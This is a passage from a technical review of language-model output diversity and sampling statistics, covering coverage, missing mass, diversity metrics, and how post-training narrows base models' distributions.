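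The effective number also ignores how similar the different outputs are. As *Entropy and Diversity* points out, the formula gives a forest of ten species of larch the same diversity as a forest of ten very different trees. Other measures, such as the Vendi score, take similarity into account.

### How many different outputs the draws contain

Adding up the coverage formula over all outputs gives the expected number of different ones in n draws:

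expected distinct outputs = Σ [1 − (1−p)ⁿ]

The model with one dominant answer produces about 96 different answers in 1,000 draws, on average. If 50 of the 1,000 rare answers are brilliant, or dangerous, their combined probability is 0.005 per draw, and 1,000 draws have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A user who took the effective number of 1.2 to be the number of answers within reach would expect to find almost nothing beyond the usual answer.

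Compare this with a model that has only 100 possible answers, all equally likely:

| | One dominant answer, 1,000 rare ones | 100 equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, 1/Σp² | 1.2 | 100 |
| Effective number, exponential of entropy | 2.8 | 100 |
| Distinct answers in 1,000 draws | 96 | 100 |
| Distinct answers in 10,000 draws | 633 | 100 |

At 1,000 draws the two models are about level, and at 10,000 the one with the low effective number is far ahead. A model with a low effective number can therefore have a long reach, but it need not. A model that only ever gives two answers, with probabilities of 0.894 and 0.106, also has an order-2 effective number of 1.2.

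With a real model, nobody knows all the probabilities, but the draws themselves give some idea of what is still missing. Statisticians call the total probability of the outputs that have not yet appeared the missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give its expected value after n draws as Σ p(1−p)ⁿ, which is 9% for the first model after 1,000 draws. They also recount how Alan Turing came to the standard way of estimating it while working on the Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is

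chance that the next draw is new ≈ (number of outputs that appear exactly once) / n

An output with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n+1)·p(1−p)ⁿ. Summing this over all outputs and dividing by n + 1 gives exactly the expected missing mass after n draws. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity for text continuations. In the example, 1,000 draws contain about 90 answers that appear once, so the estimate is also about 9%.

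*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to language-model outputs, together with the Chao1 estimator, which predicts the total number of possible outputs. If f₁ outputs appear once and f₂ appear twice, Chao1 adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found. In the example, f₁ averages 90.5 and f₂ averages 4.5, which gives the correct total of about 1,000. But f₂ is so small that chance can change the result a lot. Chao1 would give about 1,460 if f₂ were 3, and about 780 if it were 6. It also tends to underestimate the total when the rare outputs differ in probability.

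Paraphrases are a problem here too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* groups outputs by their wording, and notes that counting paraphrases separately inflates the estimate. If 1,000 long answers are all worded differently, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. The next text will almost certainly be new, but it may well repeat an earlier idea.

The estimate is also least reliable for very rare outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses it for facts that occur once in training data, gives an absolute error margin that shrinks like 1/√n. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but is useless to someone who plans to draw ten million answers. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the relative error need not vanish as n grows unless the probabilities of rare outputs fall off in a regular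 way.

### Coverage and voting

The MATH-500 log is a real case in which coverage rose well above single-draw accuracy even though the effective number of answers was low. Bay and Yearick compared only the final answers, so two different solutions that end in the same number count as one. By the 1/Σp² measure, the median problem had only about 13 effective answers among its 256 draws. A single draw was right about 27% of the time, but coverage at 256 draws was 0.88. Some of that coverage is probably luck, since the grader checks only the final answer and a wrong argument can end in the right number.

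A user without a grader has to choose among the 256 answers in some other way, often by voting, which returns the most frequent answer. On this log, voting was right on 45% of problems by about 64 draws and hardly improved after that. Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers the identifiability gap. It was much smaller for the stronger models on GSM8K, where coverage was 1.00 and voting reached 0.87 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.97 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

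Voting stops improving because a larger vote only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. A single draw is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 draws about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. Coverage is practically 100% at 100 draws. If all the wrong answers were spread thinly instead, the vote would nearly always be right, even though 70% of the draws would still be wrong. This second situation is common in the log, where the right answer was the most common one on 45% of problems, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20%.

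The effective number of answers is thus a reasonable guide to how many draws a vote can use. Bay and Yearick conclude more broadly that the 256 tries "reduce to about thirteen", which is wrong for coverage, as their own model of problem difficulty shows. They model success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With the log's average of 0.27 and correlation of 0.40, the model predicts coverage of about 0.68 at 13 draws and 0.90 at 256, where the measured value is 0.88. It also predicts that the share of unsolved problems falls slowly, roughly as n to the power −0.4, so each halving takes about 5.5 times as many draws.

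They recommend about 1/ρ draws per problem to estimate a benchmark average, and a number on the order of the effective number of answers for a vote. They set no limit when a reliable checker is available. They also predict that sampling settings that spread the answers out more will raise the level at which voting stops improving, but they leave testing this to later work.

### Draws that depend on one another

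The coverage formula no longer holds if the model sees its earlier answers. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) compared independent sampling with this kind of sampling in machine translation. With two independent draws, the second exactly matched the first about 90% of the time. When the model saw its first translation, it almost never repeated it exactly. With larger budgets, however, the model repeated translations more often when it saw its earlier ones than when it sampled independently.

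For the best of a long series of dependent draws, statisticians have a measure called the extremal index, written θ (not the success rate that used this letter above). Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, give the defining approximation, for a high threshold u:

P(best of n ≤ u) ≈ P(one draw ≤ u)^(nθ)

The best of n dependent draws behaves like the best of nθ independent ones, where the index θ is the reciprocal of the average size of clusters of extreme values. If each value in a series is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers, every extreme number appears three times in a row. Then θ is 1/3, and the largest of 3,000 values behaves like the largest of 1,000 independent ones.

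Strong correlation does not always reduce this reach. In a series where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, 19 values are worth about one independent value for estimating the average. But if the noise is normal, θ is 1, so in a long enough series the correlation does not reduce the reach of the maximum. With heavier-tailed noise (a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom), θ is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The same series can therefore have a small effective sample size for its average and a large one for its maximum.

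Independent samples from a fixed prompt have an extremal index of 1, even when they are repetitive. The index is harder to apply to sequential sampling because it assumes a stationary series, while each new answer is added to the prompt for the next.

### Using draws from one model to study another distribution

A researcher may have draws from a post-trained model but want an average over the base model's outputs. Importance sampling does this by giving each draw a weight w, equal to its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Outputs that the model produces too rarely get large weights. If a few draws carry most of the weight, the average is unreliable, and the usual measure of this is

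importance-weighting sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

which approximates n/(1 + variance of w). As *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes, this rule, due to Kong, ignores which quantity one is averaging. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, go through its derivation and conclude that it rests on too many approximations to be a reasonable estimate.

The formula can fail badly for rare outputs. Suppose the reference distribution gives half its probability to a group of outputs that the model produces once in a million draws, and otherwise matches the model. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss the group. All the weights are then equal, and the formula gives 1,000, although the sample misses half of the reference distribution. With the true variance of the weights, it would give 0.004.

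Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a better rule. They prove that about e^KL draws are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of the reference distribution from the model. A divergence of 7 nats requires about 1,100 draws, and one of 14 requires about 1.2 million. The rule holds only if ln w is usually close to its average, the KL divergence, for outputs from the reference distribution. This condition fails in the example with the missing group, where ln w is −0.7 for half of these outputs and 13.1 for the other half. The average is 6.2, so e^KL is only about 500, but it takes around a million draws to find the group at all.

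Conversely, e^KL can be huge for reasons unrelated to a target. Suppose every text involves 1,000 choices between two equivalent phrasings. The model picks the first phrasing half the time, and the reference distribution picks it 60% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis treat this binomial example in general form. Each choice adds about 0.02 nats, for a total of about 20, so e^KL is roughly 560 million. If phrasing doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, the model may still find a correct proof as quickly as the reference distribution would.

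Chatterjee and Diaconis also treat rare events, a result that *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) takes up. To estimate how likely a rare event A is under the reference distribution, the relevant divergence is that of the reference distribution restricted to A. Its exponential splits into two factors:

draws needed ≈ (1 / model's probability of A) × e^(KL within A)

The first factor is the usual 1/p. The second accounts for the extra samples needed to match the reference distribution's proportions among the outputs in A, so it doesn't apply when the goal is to find any one output in A.

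Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study a version of this problem for selection, which is how many draws a selector needs to pick one that looks as if it came from the reference distribution. If no weight exceeds M, the selector can accept a draw of weight w with probability w/M and return an accepted one. This succeeds with probability 1 − δ after about M·ln(1/δ) draws, or about 4,600 draws for a maximum weight of 1,000 and a 1% failure rate. If only the KL divergence is known, the guarantee is much weaker, because getting within a total variation distance of ε can take about e^(KL/ε) draws. For a divergence of 1 and an ε of 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws.

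### Equivalent draws

For the question of how much reach post-training costs, the most direct measure is the number of draws from a reference distribution that would hit a given target as often as n draws from the model at hand. Let p be the target's probability under the model and q its probability under the reference distribution. Setting the two coverages equal gives

equivalent draws = n · ln(1−p) / ln(1−q) ≈ n·p/q when both are small

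If post-training lowers the probability of some event from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 draws from the post-trained model have about the same chance of producing the event at least once as 100 draws from the base model, 9.5%. Matching 10,000 draws from the base model would take a million draws from the post-trained model.

The result applies to one target, not to the model as a whole. If the same training raises the probability of a correct solution from 1% to 10%, then 100 draws from the trained model are as likely to include a correct solution as about 1,050 from the base model. The trained model's draws can therefore be a hundredth as useful as the base model's for one purpose and ten times as useful for another, and neither figure can be calculated from the model's effective number of outputs.

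Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, extend this comparison from one target to a whole distribution. They measure the share of outputs drawn from the reference distribution that the model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does. They prove that a small share is sufficient, and in general necessary, for best-of-n to match the reference with on the order of N draws. In the example with the missing group, the share is one half for every N up to 500,000, which correctly shows that half of the reference distribution is out of practical reach with fewer draws than that.

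This share is at most KL/ln(N/e), but for long texts the KL divergence is usually a poor indicator of it. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to output length, while the share did not grow with length. During training, the divergence kept improving even when the share got worse. For large N, the share predicted pass@N better than the divergence did.

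Chen and colleagues point out that one generally cannot compute the share when the reference distribution is human text, because nobody knows the probability of a given text under that distribution. With an open model, anyone can compute the probability of a text under both the base and post-trained versions. Computing the probability of an idea is harder, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it.

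## Measuring how alike a model's outputs are

Researchers cannot compute the probability of an idea directly, so they sample answers to each prompt, usually 10 to 50, and measure how much the answers differ. The result depends on what they count as a difference, because two answers can make the same point in different words, or use nearly the same words to make opposite points.

### Five ways to compare answers

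The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A set of answers with many different n-grams has varied wording. Longer answers contain more n-grams, so Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for length, called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD. If the answers contain T n-grams in total, U of them different, and the vocabulary has V entries, then

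EAD = U / (V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely ones, which follows from the coverage formula.

N-gram overlap is a poor guide to whether two outputs mean the same thing. "Time is a river that never stops" expresses the same idea as "time flows like an endless stream", but they share only the word "time". It has more overlap with "time is a thief", which starts with the same three words but expresses a different idea.

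Embedding models come closer to measuring similarity in meaning. They convert a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A common measure of variety, embedding distance, is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. However, answers to the same prompt share a topic, format and tone, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Averaging also hides rare alternatives. A set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8 gets the same score as one in which two-thirds of the pairs are at 0.85 and the rest at 0.7.

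Answers can also differ by contradicting one another. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average over all pairs of answers, and subtract the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score near 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs implication. Because the classifier learned from single sentences, the program compares longer answers sentence by sentence, in order. Two answers that make the same points in a different order may therefore look unrelated. A high score can also come from either a real range of opinion or incoherence, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

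In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) group answers by functional equivalence. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To count a model's distinct answers, a program goes through the answers in order, compares each with a random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if the classifier finds no match.

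The count depends on the classifier's accuracy, which on the remaining 100 pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs at random, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average instead of one. It can also merge answers that differ, which lowers the count.

The Vendi score avoids a yes-or-no decision about each pair. For K answers, one arranges the cosine similarities in a K × K table, divides every entry by K, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. They add up to one, and each measures how much of the set lies along one of several perpendicular directions. The score is

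Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

This score is the effective number of order 1, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1+s)/2 and (1−s)/2. The score ranges from 1 for identical answers, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0, to 2 for unrelated answers, whose eigenvalues are both 1/2. With a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

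For sixteen answers the same calculation gives these values:

| Sixteen answers | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| All identical | 1 |
| 15 copies of one idea and 1 of another, similarity 0.7 | 1.15 |
| 8 copies each of two ideas, similarity 0.7 | 1.53 |
| 16 different ideas, every pair at similarity 0.7 | 3.88 |
| 16 answers with no similarity at all | 16 |

Different ideas in answer to one prompt can realistically have a pairwise similarity of 0.7, so sixteen of them may have a Vendi score of about 4. The 3.4 and 1.8 "distinct answers" for Olmo 3 are also Vendi scores, so they are useful for comparing models but are not counts of ideas.

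### Where to draw the line

Counting near-duplicates requires choosing a similarity threshold. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100 of them. They sampled 50 answers to each selected request from every model, at temperature 1, and averaged the similarity within each set of 50. Across the 25 models they report in detail, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection, mostly to unrelated prompts, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks like near-repetition.

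Schaeffer and colleagues object that any coherent writer, human or machine, who answered the same question repeatedly would produce answers with a similarity far above 0.2. A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways, using answers Jiang's team had shared from 43 models. For 50 prompts, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. For another method, applied to 15 prompts, a language model read 100 answers per prompt and labelled their core ideas. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels.

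| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report them | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different labelled ideas | 54% | 20% |

The figures for all pairs come from min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling gave values at least as high. Counting every pair above 0.8 as duplicates would include between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas, and a threshold of 0.7 would include more than half. Pairs overall exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so this stricter comparison still shows repetition, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

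The number of groups is even less stable. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to 2,150 metaphors for time from the same 43 models. One method found 4 groups, another found 5, and the third found 42 or 44, depending on how many dimensions of the embedding it used. Labelling the answers by what they compare time to gave 144 images, or 78 without one model that answered with long lists. Yet 90.2% of the answers included a river. A count of groups doesn't reflect how common each group is, so it can be high even when nearly all the answers are alike.

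Time is also an unusually easy topic for showing repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, silence and travel, and individual models' answers varied least on time.

Their own sample of 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives some evidence about newer models. Each model wrote 50 metaphors on each topic. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues found for the previous generation. The two studies used different prompts, and the average combines old and new models, so the comparison can't show whether the newest models are slightly more or less repetitive. But it suggests that developers had not removed the repetition by early 2026.

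Models also resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues compared 1,250 answers to a prompt from 25 models, the 50 most similar typically came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that those 50 would come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable, and from only one if the models had nothing in common. Dividing a fixed number of samples among several models therefore probably adds some variety, but less than one would expect from the number of models.

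Neither team has a human comparison for these prompts. A river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that favours it may be reproducing people's habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect crowdworkers' answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### People as a comparison

*NoveltyBench* includes answers from only eight people, all authors of the paper. They answered 100 prompts that invite varied responses, such as naming a capital city in Africa or the best car to buy in 2023. Another 1,000 prompts came from real conversations. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 chat models at temperature 1. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 functionally distinct answers out of ten, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The eight people's answers were more varied than those of most of the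 models, even though all eight worked or studied at one institution.

In Zhang and colleagues' printed examples, GPT-4o recommends the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, while the eight people each name a different car. The researchers point out that one person asked eight times would probably repeat the same car. Comparing one model with a population is appropriate if the reference distribution is human writing as a whole, but it does not show that a model is more repetitive than a person.

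These models are now old, so the figures show how repetitive chat models were in early 2025. Because all of them had already been post-trained, the figures don't show how much of the repetition came from post-training.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Isolating the effect of post-training requires comparing versions of the same model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF reduced variety both among repeated answers to one input and across different inputs.

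*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three used the open Tulu recipe: one with supervised fine-tuning only, one with DPO, and one with the full sequence of training stages. Across 1,500 requests for a random integer from 0 to 10, all the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

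When the models had to list ten random numbers at once, the totals for each number became more even, but for a different reason. A truly random list of ten numbers from this range most often contains three repeats, and so did the base models' lists, but the post-trained models' lists most often contained none. Counting how often each number appears would not reveal this difference.

West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The opponent saw the model's probabilities for its next move and chose the best reply. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the 70-billion-parameter models. In hide and seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places.

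| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The poetry test is closer to best-of-n. For each of four topics, people compared 15 short poems, five from the base model and five from each of two post-trained versions, and a statistical ranking picked a winner. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the three models were equally original, the chance of this would be 1 in 81. A post-trained model wrote the most pleasant poem on every topic.

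The contest for overall preference is the most informative for best-of-n. The base model's poems had the worst median rank, 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them won one of the four contests. This is what to expect from a model whose scores have a lower mean and a wider spread, although a single win could easily be luck. Originality and preference were almost uncorrelated, at −0.08, so whether the base model or a post-trained one produces the winner depends largely on the scorer.

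### Larger models and a training remedy

In *NoveltyBench*, larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones in the same family. For Google's Gemma 2, the number of distinct answers out of ten fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.25 at 9 billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it fell from 6.74 at 1 billion to 2.49 at 70 billion. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was an exception at 3.20, as was GPT-4o, which was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini.

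Some of the small models' variety consists of bad answers. Zhang and colleagues also computed a utility score out of ten, in which a repeated answer gets no points, a new one gets points for quality, and later answers count for less. The smallest Llama had the most distinct answers of all 20 models but scored 2.81, compared with 3.76 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested whether this trend comes from size itself. They took four sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and had every model write stories beginning "Once upon a time". They then used a language model to give each story one-word labels for eight features, including its setting, genre and main character, and averaged the entropies of the labels. Larger base models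 wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, and the gap between base and tuned models widened with size.

They attribute this to larger models imitating the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In their own training runs, models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

As a remedy they propose that the model write a few tags before its answer, such as a location, a topic and the people involved. During pretraining, the model learns from documents that already contain such tags, which another language model has written. During fine-tuning, it learns how to answer given the tags but receives almost no training on the tags themselves. The choice of subject should then stay about as varied as it was in pretraining, while the writing improves. Springer and colleagues trained small models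 from scratch to test this, with the following average entropies for stories:

| Version | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| With tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Trained with tags, but answering without them | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, the method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 36.4%, compared with 35.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Without the tags, the same trained model is about as repetitive as an ordinary one (last row), so the variety comes from sampling the tags.

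These runs do not reproduce the fall in variety as models get larger. With ordinary fine-tuning, entropy was roughly flat from 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters, and the gap widened only because the base models improved. The method also needs tagged pretraining data, so fine-tuning alone cannot add it to a finished model. Springer and colleagues suggest tags for proof strategy but did not try them, so it is unknown whether the method would preserve different approaches to a proof.

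### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Earlier studies variously attributed the main loss of diversity to supervised fine-tuning, DPO or the reward step. The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 allow a more careful comparison. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including news summaries, stories, mathematics, programming and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and used about 500 prompts for most tasks.

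The versions belong to three families. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering and were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. The Instruct models answer directly. They started from the fine-tuned Think model and were fine-tuned further on about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources. Both families then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO.

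The table gives the change at each stage in embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Family | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two families end with almost the same variety but lose it at different stages, so neither fine-tuning nor DPO removes a fixed amount. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since Think learned from only two teachers. Instruct is harder to interpret because it inherited the Think model's losses. Its broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost, and DPO then removed most of what had been restored. RL-Zero kept its variety but reached only 50% to 61% accuracy on GSM8K, against 93% for Think.

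The average Vendi score fell from 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for both final models. Think went from 2.1 to 1.3 on GSM8K and from 6.9 to 2.6 on stories. On the rough scale of the sixteen-answer table, 3.4 is close to the score for sixteen different ideas, and 1.8 is closer to the score for two or three. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model from Schaeffer and colleagues, so a similarity of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in both papers. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' less varied stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

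Wording often became more varied as meaning converged. On stories, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its EAD rose on 10 of the 15 tasks and fell on the other five, mostly mathematics and code. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models produce many phrasings of the same content. Part of the rise may instead reflect base models repeating phrases within a single long answer. Because EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 answers, such repetition would lower a base model's score even when the answers are about different things.

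Contradiction changed much less than embedding distance. On questions about contested values, the NLI score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, although their embedding distance had fallen by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think still expresses a range of opinions in a uniform style or contradicts itself.

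They also tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing, by making the Think models answer without it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points and variety did not recover, so they conclude that the narrowing comes from what the model has learned, not from the format of its answers. They overlook an exception in summaries of Reddit posts, where embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, almost matching the base model's 0.35. Quality also fell sharply on these summaries, so the extra variety may have been mostly errors.

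All these measurements cover only final answers, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before comparing outputs. A model could reach the same answer through different reasoning and still look repetitive.

### Lost errors and lost ideas

Part of the fall in variety is welcome, because wrong answers tend to differ more than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues report that Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) see the loss as largely quality control, because post-training removes noise that made up part of the base model's apparent variety.

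Karouzos and colleagues tested whether variety falls after post-training only because the model makes fewer errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. If fewer errors were the whole explanation, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The share of the fall that remained among correct answers was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP, and under 10% on another programming benchmark, HumanEval. This suggests that fewer errors explain almost all of the fall on HumanEval but very little of it on the formatting test.

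The programming figures are unreliable. In the paper's appendix, the average distance on MBPP falls from 0.291 to 0.089 for all of Think's answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 for correct ones, which would make the share about 65%, not 38%. For HumanEval, one table gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% and another as 18%. The method also needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's average covers mainly the problems it solves more often. The structure of correct programs does seem to narrow on MBPP, where the average difference between two programs falls from 0.93 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on HumanEval it falls only from 0.59 to 0.53.

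Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They measured quality and variety together, by running generated programs and by using language models to judge ordinary text. Preference-tuned models had more variety among their high-quality outputs. This is compatible with a large overall loss of variety. For example, if a base model gives 16 different answers of which 2 are usable, and a tuned model gives only 4 different answers, all usable, the tuned model has a quarter of the variety but twice as many usable answers. For best-of-n with a good scorer, the number of different usable answers matters more, because the scorer discards the rest.

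On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that 16 near-identical answers carry no independent information. But Think also had little room to improve. Each model found the right answer at least once in 16 tries on only 94% to 97% of the problems, so choosing among Think's answers could have raised its accuracy by at most about four points.

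A fairer test compares models of equal accuracy. On the algebra part of the MATH benchmark, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models differ in other ways too, but the Think model's smaller gain can't be explained by it having less room to improve.

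Coverage gives a less tidy picture. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one draw and in at least one of 16.

| Benchmark | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.6 → 14.0 | 81.2 → 98.2 | 87.7 → 95.7 |
| MBPP | 23.9 → 54.0 | 37.8 → 53.2 | 44.1 → 58.0 |
| MATH, algebra | 50.0 → 75.6 | 70.8 → 81.2 | 76.8 → 78.8 |

On HumanEval, Think solves more problems with one draw, but Instruct solves more with 16. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reversal to Think repeating its solutions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at 16 draws is about four problems, but the same reversal occurs in algebra, which makes it less likely to be chance. A general measure of variety would not have predicted the reversal. By embedding distance, Instruct's outputs on HumanEval were less varied than Think's (0.093 against 0.117), although its correct programs differed slightly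 more in structure.

The base model is far behind on HumanEval and does not catch up within 16 draws. On MBPP it starts 14 points behind Instruct but matches it at 16 draws, so that many draws can be enough to cancel the advantage of post-training. Studies with hundreds or thousands of draws are a better test of whether the base model eventually overtakes the post-trained one.

### What sixteen answers cannot show

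None of these studies of open-ended answers measures how likely a model is to take rare approaches. If an approach is absent from 16 answers, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 17%. The limit is about 26% for the ten answers in *NoveltyBench* and about 6% for the 50 in *Artificial Hivemind*.

Suppose two models give the same standard answer to a prompt 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, one model always gives the same alternative, while the other chooses among a thousand. In a sample of 16 draws from either model, all 16 will be the standard answer 85% of the time, so the two models' Vendi scores will be nearly identical. After 100,000 draws, the first model will have produced two different answers and the second about 630.

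Averaging over 500 prompts makes the typical score more precise but does not help with this problem, because each score still comes from 16 answers to one prompt. Pooling the prompts can reveal a rare behaviour common to many of them, such as refusing to answer, but not a rare solution to a single prompt. A fall in the Vendi score from 3.4 to 1.8 is therefore good evidence that the bulk of the distribution has narrowed, but an output with a one-in-a-million probability could have become a hundred times rarer, or a hundred times more common, without changing either figure.

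## Two ways training can narrow a distribution

Post-training can make a rare output rarer or more common, and two formulas help explain why. Reweighting multiplies each output's probability by a function of its reward, which favours outputs that score well. Sharpening raises each probability to a power above one, which favours outputs that were already likely. Someone who draws 10,000 answers and keeps the best usually gains from reweighting, but sharpening can make nearly all the draws useless.

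### The two formulas

In RLHF, developers usually train a model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference. The distribution that does best under this objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward of output y, and ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total. The objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), so no distribution beats π* itself. A small β means a weak penalty and strong reweighting.

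Suppose the reference model's rewards follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Reweighting adds r/β to the exponent −(r−μ)²/(2σ²). Completing the square gives another normal curve with mean μ + σ²/β and the same standard deviation, so the curve moves towards higher rewards without getting narrower. The same shift appeared earlier for best-of-n.

Sharpening by a power γ > 1 gives

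π_γ(y) = π(y)^γ / Σ π(y′)^γ

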